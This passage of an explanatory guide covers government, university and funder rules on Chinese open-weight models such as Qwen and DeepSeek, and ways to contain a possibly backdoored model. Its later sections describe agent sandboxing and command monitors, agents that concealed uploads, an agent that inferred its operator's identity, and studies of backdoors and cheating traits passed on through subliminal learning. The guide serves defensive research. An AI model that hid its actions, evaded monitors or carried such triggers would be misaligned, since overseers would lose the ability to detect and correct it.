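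The order has no general research exception. Only an agency can request an exemption, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides whether to grant it. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) gives a limit of 60 days from the date of the order for these requests. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice appeared. Some agencies may well have applied by then, but a researcher who first heard of the order in October was probably too late to ask an agency to apply.

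The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) and the Director of National Intelligence have issued separate orders under the same 2018 law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that these orders give no reasons and that the civilian order is broader because it covers products built with DeepSeek. A contractor who works for several agencies therefore has to compare the orders' definitions.

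None of these orders names Alibaba. In September 2026 an Alibaba model was found on a US federal website, embarrassing a government that had spent months warning companies about Chinese AI. A civilian agency using Alibaba's Qwen would not have broken the DeepSeek order, but the incident shows that the government cannot be sure where Chinese models are running in its own systems, which makes any wider ban difficult to enforce.

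### Bills that would go further

The Senate's defence bill for 2027, S. 4784, would widen the restrictions. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026 (*Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Section 1651 of that version names ten companies and also covers derivative models.

A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House passed a separate version eight days later. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it, and that text may omit section 1651. The previous year's act became law in mid-December, so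 a contractor making a decision in December 2026 should check whether a final act exists.

The rule on derivative models would probably be harder to follow than the list of companies. A contractor using a model with an American name would need to know whether it was built from Chinese weights, and the vendor may not have disclosed this.

Several other bills deal with Chinese AI, and none of them binds anyone yet:

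- The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) is a House bill.
- The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121) dates from 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after the release of R1. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's blog post, compares the concerns behind such moves to those that led to the federal purchasing ban on Huawei.
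- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models by querying them, and consider sanctions. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are potential targets.
- A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

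The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

An outright ban on private use is less likely than any of these, partly for constitutional reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks banning freely downloadable models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. No court appears to have decided whether publishing or downloading weights counts as speech. Remler, the CNAS analyst quoted earlier, thinks the administration may also worry about harming start-ups that depend on Chinese models. Both men favour purchasing rules that discourage government suppliers from using the models, along with published findings about the risks.

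### The House inquiry into Airbnb, Cursor's maker and DoorDash

The inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China shows where such purchasing rules might extend next. It began in April 2026, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The committees first wrote to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later examined the delivery company DoorDash.

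Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb had built Alibaba models into its customer support, that Anysphere had based its main model on one from Moonshot, and that DoorDash had approved and deployed several Chinese model families. Airbnb said in July that most of its AI was American and that the few Chinese open models it used ran only through approved US-based providers.

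If Airbnb's account is right, its customers' messages did not go to Alibaba. But in their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also argue that a company adopting a model takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. American hosting cannot address that concern. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace, and argue that altered and renamed models would be harder to trace than radios on towers.

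The comparison with Huawei works better for the cost of replacement than for spying. Replacing a model that a company has built its products around can take months, and the committees can point to real dependence. But a laboratory that stores a copy of a model for an experiment is much less dependent on Alibaba than a rural phone company was on Huawei.

The report's 12 recommendations have no legal force. They include prohibiting Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. If Congress adopted the recommendation on contract work, a university could no longer use Qwen on federal contracts, but the rule would not affect its other projects.

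A disclosure rule for Chinese models was also reportedly under discussion in November 2026, though it too is only a proposal. Such a rule would help with hidden origins, because buyers can't follow a ban on derivatives without knowing which products contain them. It would probably mean some paperwork for most research groups, since they usually know which weights they downloaded.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of large-scale *distillation*, which is training a model on another model's answers. The advisory does not forbid anyone to use these companies' models, and an accusation of copying is not evidence of a backdoor.

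### What the Entity List does

The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send certain goods, software or technology without a licence. In April 2026 the House select committee on China wanted the department to assess DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the list. Listing would restrict exports to these developers, but would not by itself make their models illegal to use.

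The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025. The company has since released more models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and their weights are on Hugging Face, an American website. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's own standards agency, NIST, downloaded GLM-5.2 from there.

This is possible because the list controls what people send to Zhipu, not what they download from it. But a group that uses GLM could need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished technical data or software, or to include controlled technical information in a prompt to its hosted service. Publishing a paper or posting a bug report publicly is usually fine, because US export rules generally don't apply to published information.

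Listing can still have indirect effects. It is one way a developer can become a "covered artificial intelligence company" under section 1532, although a company domiciled in China meets that definition anyway. Listing can also make it harder for a developer to get American chips, which may slow its work on future models.

Treasury sanctions would be a bigger threat to users, and the Treasury Secretary has not ruled them out for Moonshot. When the Treasury blocks a foreign company, Americans generally may not have any dealings with it. The main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Someone could argue that openly published weights qualify, but this is untested, and a university's lawyers would probably tell the group to stop new downloads until the government clarified the position.

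### US states

Several states acted against DeepSeek before Congress did. New York, Texas and Virginia restricted it in early 2025, and Tennessee has also limited its use by government personnel. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* also reports early federal bans, with the Pentagon's IT agency starting to block DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barring it from government devices.

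The state measures mostly concern government employees, devices and networks. They responded to an app that had suddenly become popular, and they do not always make clear whether someone may run the weights offline on a state-owned computer. They do not normally apply to private universities. Staff at a public university may count as state employees, or their laptops as state devices, so they should read their state's order before using DeepSeek at work.

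### Other countries

Governments elsewhere have also concentrated on DeepSeek, and on its app more than its weights.

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over concerns about user data collection and possible leaks. The country's privacy regulator also had new downloads of the app suspended for about two months. Neither step stopped Korean developers from building on Chinese weights, the basis for nearly half of the new models in the study mentioned earlier.

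On 4 February 2025, Australia issued a mandatory direction requiring government bodies to remove DeepSeek products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. The term "products" is broad enough to include weights on a government computer. The direction does not bind private companies or citizens.

Taiwan's digital ministry has told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek. The restriction also applies to staff of public schools and state-owned enterprises, so it covers more of the public sector than Australia's. The ministry was concerned about information leaking to China, but its instruction did not depend on where the model ran.

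The Czech Republic has addressed local use most directly. In July 2025 the government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration, after a warning from the national cyber security agency, NÚKIB. The warning covers the company's apps, websites and APIs, but exempts its open models if they run locally, have no contact with the company's servers and are open to inspection. A Czech government laboratory could therefore keep using the weights in an offline setup like the one described earlier.

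The Czech approach fits the stated danger much better than the American order, because data can't leak to DeepSeek from a machine that never contacts it. The Czech approach would not help if the weights contained a backdoor that made the model write faulty code. If that is the main worry, banning all of a developer's models makes more sense, but the ban would need a justification other than servers in China.

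| Place | Whom the measure binds | What it covers | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Staff of the ministries that blocked it | The DeepSeek service | Not affected by a block on the service |
| Australia | Government bodies | Products, apps and web services | Probably covered |
| Taiwan | Government agencies, public schools, state enterprises, critical infrastructure | DeepSeek | No stated exception |
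| Czech Republic | Public administration | Products, apps, websites and APIs | Allowed under conditions |

These measures would leave most groups free to use Qwen. But a visiting researcher or a joint project may bring in another country's rules. If a Taiwanese public institution and a Texan state university share a server, both sets of restrictions on DeepSeek can apply to it.

### China's draft export controls

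China could also cut off the supply of models. In July 2026 Outlook India reported that Beijing was considering restricting overseas access to China's leading models, and in October China drafted export controls that could do this. The government can still change or abandon the draft.

The rules would bind the developers in China, so a Western group would not break Chinese law simply by keeping a model it already had. The group would be affected if Alibaba or Moonshot needed permission to publish new weights abroad and didn't get it. China set a precedent in 2020 when it added certain recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

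A control of this kind could cut off foreign customers of a hosted service in a day, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Those people could also keep sharing their copies of Qwen3, because its Apache 2.0 licence describes the user's permissions as perpetual and irrevocable.

The group would lose access to the next version. If someone found a serious flaw in Qwen3.8-27B after the controls took effect, Alibaba might be unable to release a corrected model abroad. Once the official page was gone, the group would also be more tempted to use copies from strangers, with no official hashes to check them against.

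The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This shouldn't affect a typical university group, but it might affect a company that wants to turn the group's research into a product.

A group planning a multi-year study should therefore store the weights now, together with the small files, the licence, the revision identifier and the official hashes. It should also keep the software version that ran the model, because future versions may drop support for that model.

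## Rules set by universities, laboratories, companies and research funders

Government rules can apply to researchers outside government, because universities accept conditions when they take government money or connect to government computers. Universities, employers and computing centres also add their own rules. Those that name a Chinese model developer usually name DeepSeek. The group with Qwen3.8-27B therefore has to find out who funds the work, who owns the machine and what its university has decided for the whole campus.

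### How one federal memo reached a whole campus

The US Department of Energy funds a large amount of university research and oversees 17 national laboratories. In March 2025, its chief information officer sent a memo about DeepSeek to his counterparts across the department. According to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, the memo barred people from using DeepSeek and its products on the department's equipment or on personal devices used to access its networks. It allowed conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories.

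Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs Idaho National Laboratory for the department, was instructed on 17 April to apply the memo. Two weeks later, *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements* (Wilcox, 2025) extended it to the company's subcontractors and their subcontractors, which contract lawyers call a *flow-down*. Anyone who found DeepSeek on the department's equipment, or on a device that could reach its network, had to report it to the laboratory's security chief. Wilcox added that personal use on other devices was outside the department's purview.

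George Mason University's research funding office posted the letter. The memo could therefore apply to a student whose professor held one of these subcontracts, even if the student had never dealt with the department.

In August 2025, the University of Idaho's heads of information technology and research told staff that the Department of Energy's ban on DeepSeek included downloadable "open weights" (Ewart and Nomura, 2025, *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*). By their account, the ban covered equipment the university had bought with the department's money and anything connected to its network. They then went further, blocking DeepSeek on all university networks and university-managed computers and telling employees, including those without Department of Energy grants, to delete any copies they had downloaded.

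Wilcox's letter does not mention equipment bought with the department's money. Under ordinary federal grant rules, such equipment usually belongs to the university, so it is unclear whether a server bought with a grant counts as the department's property. A group elsewhere that wants to run DeepSeek on such a server should ask the grant's programme officer first.

Ewart gave another reason to the student newspaper, The Argonaut. Its article *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025) reports that Idaho requires vendors to certify that the Chinese government doesn't own or operate them, and that the university had no such certificate for DeepSeek. The memo doesn't treat a free download as a purchase from a vendor, but if the university did, it would need a certificate from Alibaba as well.

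### National laboratories and shared supercomputers

Computing centres have the most direct control, because users must accept their terms to get an account. C3+3, a programme through which Idaho universities use Idaho National Laboratory's supercomputers, prohibits DeepSeek's weights on those machines. Its policy doesn't mention Qwen or any other Chinese model.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has one of the more detailed procedures. Its *LC LLM Model Download Decision Guide* tells users to write down what they want a model for, which data it will process and exactly which version they want. They must then find out where the model was developed and whether any restriction applies. DeepSeek's weights are a "hard stop". Anyone who can't answer a question confidently has to stop and ask a security officer. The guide neither approves nor bans Qwen, so a Livermore researcher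 would probably need to ask.

Livermore's guide also warns that a permitted model may have been trained on the output of a banned one. This warning would apply to the small Qwen-based models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. It could also apply to an American model trained partly on text from DeepSeek, although users can seldom find this out unless the developer discloses it.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prefers that staff use models it already hosts. According to its hosting advice, staff who run their own must keep checking that those models are still approved. A project lasting several years could therefore lose permission to use its model partway through.

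Berkeley Lab, which belongs to the same department, seems much more relaxed. *CBorg*, a web page for the laboratory's AI portal, lists Qwen 2.5 Coder and DeepSeek R1 among the models running on the laboratory's own computers. The list includes Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, so the laboratory was still listing R1 after the March memo. It may have had one of the research exceptions, or the page may have been out of date. The laboratory's *Frequently Asked Questions for API Users* recommends direct access to the Qwen model for staff who want full control of its instructions. The laboratory's AI guidance for staff depends on how sensitive the data are and who provides the tool, and has no rule about a model's country of origin.

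A list of prohibited software can be misleading on its own. NERSC, the supercomputing centre at Berkeley Lab, prohibits three programs by name, none of which is an AI model. But NERSC is also a Department of Energy facility, so DeepSeek's absence from the list doesn't mean it is allowed there. Argonne National Laboratory's (2026) addendum to its supercomputer terms doesn't mention AI models either, but it requires users to follow policies published elsewhere.

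The Department of Energy's general AI policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), exempts basic and applied research and normally doesn't apply to recipients of the department's grants. Where it does apply, security officials must assess open models from any country before the laboratories adopt them. The policy leaves existing security processes in force, so it probably doesn't cancel the DeepSeek memo.

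Laboratories have used the memo's exceptions or similar ones. In August 2025 Bridget Carper, a senior technology official at the department, said two national laboratories had tested DeepSeek under documented controls. According to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and ‘positives’ may be approved*, the laboratories found some useful features that the department might approve.

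The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers computing time, uses machines run by several agencies and companies. Researchers therefore have to check the terms of the centre that hosts their allocation, and the DeepSeek ban could apply to allocations at Department of Energy laboratories.

### Whether universities ban the app or the weights

Many universities issued notices in the weeks after DeepSeek's app became popular, and their main worry was the data that the app collected. Several explicitly allow local weights:

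- UBC (2025), the University of British Columbia, bans DeepSeek's apps and website on any device that people use for university business, including their own. Its guidance then adds: "The DeepSeek Model is permitted." Users should download it from a reputable source.
- UVic, the University of Victoria, also in British Columbia, lets researchers who need the model download it and run it locally.
- At Missouri University of Science and Technology, chief information officer Robbins told researchers not to use the website, app or API. They may run the model locally or through Amazon's cloud, but only with public data.

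*Specific guidance on the use of generative AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes the public service from local copies used in research. The university calls the service unsafe for non-public information but says it "cannot speak to the safety of the local versions", which leaves researchers without a decision on whether to use them.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, allows researchers to run and fine-tune open models on its computing cluster if the models stay offline, but it bans DeepSeek's weights "due to surveillance and security concerns". The surveillance concern doesn't explain why the centre treats DeepSeek differently from Qwen, since neither model can send data to its developer while offline.

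Other notices are unclear about whether they cover the model weights or only DeepSeek's hosted services. UNSW in Sydney blocks "DeepSeek technologies and services" on its networks and devices, and sends researchers to its research office for exemptions. The University of Manitoba's newspaper, UM Today, reports that everyone must remove DeepSeek from any device that connects to the university's network, including personal ones. The university enforces this by blocking DeepSeek's web addresses, which wouldn't affect weights already downloaded from Hugging Face. The University of Wollongong also blocks access on campus, but its warning about confidential data refers to DeepSeek's "Hosted Services". A researcher at any of these universities should get written confirmation of whether the rules cover the weights before running them.

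State bans also apply at some public universities. The University at Buffalo's *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* applies New York's restrictions on campus and gives researchers an address for questions. In Virginia, William & Mary told employees, students and contractors to delete the DeepSeek application from university devices. Christopher Newport University's *Use of DeepSeek on Campus* describes the governor's order as covering "the artificial intelligence application and web site". The university has a limited exemption for research into DeepSeek and for some security research.

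Yet Virginia Tech, another public university in the state, runs a DeepSeek model for all its students and staff. Its *llm.arc.vt.edu* service offers DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on the university's own machines, and its security office has approved the service for sensitive data. This is consistent with reading the state's order as a ban on only the app and website. But Virginia Tech doesn't explain its reasoning, and Virginia has had a new governor since January 2026.

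### Universities that host Chinese models

Other universities besides Virginia Tech also offer Chinese models. Clemson University's *Available Models* lists GLM-5.1 as having long-term support, which means the university won't withdraw it mid-semester. Clemson, a US public university, offers the model even though its developer, Zhipu, is on the US Entity List. The Norwegian university NTNU hosts a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba's own account, along with GLM-5.3 and a trial version of a DeepSeek model. NTNU lists each developer's country next to the model's name so that users can apply their funder's rules.

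The largest American example is the National Research Platform, a computing service supported by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Its *Available Models* lists 11 models, seven of them from Chinese developers and none from DeepSeek. The seven include Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier relative of the model the group wants. Researchers at member institutions can use the service for free, according to UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*.

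A group that uses a hosted model runs whichever files the host has chosen. The platform's copy of GLM-5.1 is a compressed version from an individual's account, not Zhipu's. A group that has carefully verified its own download of Qwen might not notice that it was using someone else's conversion of another model.

A research sponsor may still restrict uses that the host has approved. Virginia Tech warns that its AI service may not be suitable for data covered by US defence purchasing rules or weapons export rules. The warning also applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the university offers alongside the Chinese models.

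### Employers' internal rules

In 2025, Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app but sold access to the R1 weights through its own Azure cloud. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate hearing mentioned earlier that the company banned the app because of where the data went and the risk of Chinese propaganda in the answers. Hosting R1 on Azure avoided the data problem.

An employer can forbid uses of a model that the law allows, and many companies don't publish their internal rules. A company researcher who collaborates with the university group may therefore be barred from using the shared Qwen model, even though the university permits it. It's worth asking about the company's rules before the collaborators agree on a model.

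### Caution that goes beyond a written rule

The University of Idaho's memo extends the Department of Energy's ban, as a precaution, to every university computer. Ewart and Nomura explained this partly as a way to protect the university's eligibility for federal research money. That is a reasonable motive, since blocking a website everywhere is easier than tracking which laptop belongs to which grant. The extension was the university's choice, so it is not evidence that the department required a campus-wide ban.

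The University of North Dakota blocked DeepSeek from 7 February 2025. Its *Advisory on Use of DeepSeek for Institutional Purposes* acknowledged that the university had not yet formally assessed the model's security, so the block made sense as a temporary measure.

Institutions also cite one another. Fred Hutch justified its ban partly by pointing to "emerging institutional and governmental bans". Robbins mentioned Australia, the Pentagon and proposed American legislation, while Ewart and Nomura referred to other states and agencies. Bans that rest on each other are therefore much weaker evidence of danger than the same number of separate investigations would be. UBC looked at government guidance and security companies' findings and still permitted the weights.

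All these cases concern DeepSeek. Some groups may avoid Qwen out of the same caution, but this is harder to document because researchers who choose Llama instead don't publish a notice about it.

### What funders' terms cover

Stony Brook University's *Department of Energy (DOE) Research Security Guidance* explains that the department sets requirements through funding calls, general policies and the terms of individual awards, and that the requirements vary between programmes. Two groups at the same university can therefore have different obligations to the department. Like many American universities, Stony Brook has a research-security office to help staff with these requirements.

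The department's rules are not evidence of what other funders require. Groups with money from elsewhere have to read their own awards to find out whether they restrict Chinese weights. Other funders include the US National Institutes of Health and the defence research agency DARPA; the UK's UKRI, ARIA and AI Security Institute; the EU's Horizon Europe; and private donors such as Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. The National Research Platform, a service built partly with NSF money, hosts Chinese models. But this is weak evidence about the terms of a new NSF grant, because the numbers of the awards the platform lists indicate that the NSF made them between 2015 and 2021, before these models existed.

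A proposed change to the rules for all federal grants could matter more. In July 2026 the EFI Foundation (2026), an energy think tank, commented on the proposal, which would broadly prohibit collaboration with foreign adversaries such as China, "even through indirect costs". Indirect costs are the share of a grant that pays for overheads such as buildings and shared computer systems. The proposal would also bar spending federal money on publishing or conferences without an exception.

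If the government adopts the proposal, the definition of collaboration will matter a great deal to groups that work with Chinese open models. Writing a paper with an Alibaba researcher is clearly collaboration, but downloading a public file without contacting its author isn't in the ordinary sense. Fixing a fault in Qwen with Alibaba's engineers would fall somewhere between.

### One group with two grants

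Suppose the group wants to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B on a server that the university bought with its own money. A defence grant pays one postdoctoral researcher and a philanthropic grant pays another. They plan a joint paper and want to publish the fine-tuned weights.

| | Defence grant | The same work under a defence contract | Philanthropic grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | University rules and any computing terms in the award | DeepSeek barred for the contract work; Qwen only if the Secretary of Defense issues further guidance | University rules and any terms in the award letter |
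| People | Limits on funding people who receive support from listed foreign institutions | Everyone who works on the contract | Whoever the award letter covers |
| Publications | Usually free for basic research | May need the sponsor's approval | Set by the award letter, which may require open publication |

The group should first check that the defence grant really is a grant, since section 1532 of the 2026 defence act applies to outside researchers only through contracts. If the money comes through a defence company, the professor's grant may actually be a subcontract, with clauses that the company has passed down. *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a list the Association of American Universities made for its members, omits the section. The association may have expected little effect on campus research, or it may have missed the section.

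If the funding is a true grant, the act doesn't restrict the server or the choice of Qwen. But if the defence project uses export-controlled technical information, the group needs a system approved for such information, whichever model it chooses.

Section 215 of the act, which restricts people rather than models, continues a ban on funding fundamental research when someone involved receives support from an institution on a Defense Department list. A stipend from a listed Chinese university could endanger a grant, but downloading Qwen does not count as receiving support from Alibaba. If the researcher on the philanthropic grant has such a stipend, the group should ask the research-security office before she joins the defence project.

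The joint paper has to satisfy both funders, which is usually easy if both awards are grants. But if the defence money is a contract, its sponsor may want to approve a paper that the other funder expects the group to publish openly. The group may also need the university's permission to publish the fine-tuned weights. Berkeley Lab, for example, tells staff to consult its intellectual property office before distributing any model they have developed. And if Congress adopts the Senate's clause on derivative models, defence contractors might be unable to use the group's model because it started from Qwen.

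The group can reduce these problems by keeping the two projects' experiments separate and recording which grant paid for each training run. If the defence sponsor later forbade Qwen, the researcher on the philanthropic grant could continue while the other switched models. If both projects relied on the same fine-tuned copy, the defence project would have to repeat its experiments.

A university's rules apply regardless of who funds the research. A group at the University of Idaho that wanted to use DeepSeek instead of Qwen would need an exception from the university's security office, even if a philanthropic grant funded its work.

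## Limiting the damage a compromised model could do

No test can show that Qwen3.8-27B is free of hidden triggers, so the group also has to limit what a trigger could do. A backdoor acts only through the model's output, so the damage depends on where that output goes. It might go to a file on disk, a researcher, a program that runs commands or another model in training. The same weights can be almost harmless in one experiment and dangerous in another, so it makes sense to choose precautions for each use.

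A laboratory is least exposed when it only reads a model's activations offline, more exposed when it runs benchmark questions, and more still when the model writes code that people will run. An agent with credentials can do the most damage quickly. Training data that a model generates for another model causes harm more slowly, but it can spread a problem beyond the laboratory no matter how well the group has isolated its computers.

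### Reading activations and running benchmarks

To study activations, the group feeds text into the model, saves the intermediate numbers and analyses them with its own code. After the first load on an isolated machine, the group can run every later job offline. The main drawback is inconvenience, because researchers have to copy results off the machine themselves and can't use online services that track experiments. Without a connection, even a model with a backdoor built for theft can't send anything out, though it can still give misleading results.

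Multiple-choice benchmarks are nearly as safe, since a scoring program only compares the model's answer with a key. Coding benchmarks are riskier because the scoring program runs the code the model wrote. They need the precautions for generated code described below, even if no one uses the code afterward.

A long written answer can include a link to an image, and a browser or notebook that displays the answer as formatted text may fetch the image automatically. The link's address can carry part of the conversation to an outside server. Showing answers as plain text prevents this. If another model grades the answers, it may follow instructions hidden in them, so a researcher should also grade a sample of the answers by hand.

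### Writing code that people will run

A model's code usually runs with all of the researcher's own permissions, often on a laptop that holds passwords for other systems. It is safest to treat the code as untrusted and run it first in a container, a type of sandbox, with no passwords or network access.

Code run in the container often needs extra packages. The group can keep a local copy of the packages it has approved and let the container connect only to that. If the model misspells a package name, by accident or design, the installation then fails instead of fetching an impostor package. The drawback is a delay whenever someone needs a package that isn't in the copy.

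Reading the code takes the most time. If a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour, a project that produces 3,000 lines a week needs ten hours of review, which few small groups have time for. Such groups could concentrate on the parts that open connections, handle passwords, delete files or install software, and on the calculations behind a published result.

Free scanners can check the rest for known dangerous patterns. A scanner would probably flag a password written into a program, but it could easily miss a fault like the one in the Uyghur website from CrowdStrike's tests, where the code never checked who was logged in. A model from another developer can review the code cheaply and is unlikely to share a backdoor that someone trained into Qwen. But it may well miss the same ordinary bugs, since both models probably learned from much of the same public code. If the reviewing model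 is a hosted service, the group also discloses its unpublished code to another company.

### Running an agent with credentials

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies agent isolation by tooling, host and network. Tooling isolation limits which tools the agent can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops it from escaping into the computer it runs on, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems.

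Many agents need some network access, so the group can route their traffic through a program that forwards requests only to a list of permitted destinations. This would have stopped the uploads in Cohere's test of Qwen as long as Alibaba's servers were not on the list. But if the list includes a site where anyone can open an account, such as GitHub, a backdoored agent could upload files to the attacker's account there. Even a request to read a web page can carry data in its address. The best list is short and contains mostly machines that the group controls.

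Removing secrets from the machine limits what an agent could steal. If it needs a credential, the group can issue one that works for a single project and expires within hours. But even without network access, a machine can still reveal a lot to an agent. In an AISI experiment, researchers blocked all outside connections except through internal relays to language models and told OpenClaw, an agent program, to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the research. Some of the clues came from domain names in network settings and security certificates.

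With the network closed, an agent couldn't pass such details on. They could still activate a backdoor triggered by an institution's name, because the agent might come across that name in its settings. Neutral names for machines and accounts reduce this risk, but only if people remember to use them.

The group should also record every command in a place the agent can't reach, since the SilentCall agents did not report their uploads. The program that executes the commands can send a copy of each to a second computer, where the agent has no account. This needs only an old machine and some storage, but the log can prevent damage only if a person or a program reads it in time.

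The group could use the open-source SilentCall monitor from Pallakonda and colleagues. Its first stage takes about four milliseconds per command but wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate commands on its own, so the monitor relies heavily on the second model, which judged 43% of all commands in the test. In the recommended version, that model is Qwen3.5-2B, also from Alibaba, so a group that suspects Alibaba should choose a judge from a different developer.

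Pallakonda and colleagues also tried OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge, and false alarms fell from 1.73% to 0.67%. The average delay per command rose from half a second to two seconds, which adds up to less than seven minutes a day for an agent that runs 200 commands. But the judge reads the conversation, so OpenAI would receive it. Either judge could miss malicious code inside a script, because the command that starts the script can look ordinary.

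A small laboratory doesn't have to build all this itself. AISI has published Inspect, its toolkit for testing models, and an Engineering Playbook based on its research systems. Setting up an isolated agent would probably still take a technically confident researcher several days, and someone has to maintain it. Groups that can't spare the time can have the agent propose commands and a person run them. This works for short tasks but becomes tedious over hundreds of steps.

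### How traits pass through unrelated data

Researchers often use one model, the *teacher*, to write training examples for another, the *student*. Isolating the teacher doesn't help much, because the examples are meant to leave the machine. Reading them may not help either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

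*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

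The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues found it when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 taught a copy of itself, for example, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their explanation, which is that training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

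A simplified calculation shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that records how the output changes when the weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student starts at θ₀ and takes one training step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by

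ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative for any input, so training on lists of numbers can push the student towards all of Δ, including the part that concerns owls. A student with different starting weights has no such link to Δ.

The calculation assumes that the teacher's trait came from a change in its weights, but in the owl experiment it came from an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such an instruction acts like a fixed shift in the teacher's activations, which the student learns to reproduce. In its tests, the shift measured in one OLMo-3 model helped predict the numbers written by another model of the same family, but it did not help across families.

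### What later experiments found

How strongly a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training used the smallest version of LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead. With 500,000 lists, changing all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Small laboratories often choose LoRA because it needs less memory, so they may be more exposed than large ones.

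Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a model can pass on a backdoor in the same way. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, versus 10.9% for the original model.

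The students in both experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the finished text. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, transferring the French backdoor took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 and reached 17% at best. They present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and make no claim about how often it happens in practice.

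Further experiments confirm that a shared base matters, with some exceptions. When Dubiński and colleagues used a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters, Qwen students improved, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family learned nothing. Tang and colleagues tested small models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Only 19% of these students beat every comparison model trained without the teacher's preference, compared with 97% when teacher and student were the same model. The typical gain was under one percentage point, compared with 35 when the models were the same, though one of the mismatched students gained 61.

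Subliminal learning matters more when the teacher is a stranger's fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B and the student is Alibaba's original than when Alibaba's model is both teacher and student. In the first case, the group might think it was taking only the stranger's data, but that data could also pass the teacher's traits to the student. In the second, if Alibaba had put a backdoor in the model, the student would have it from the start.

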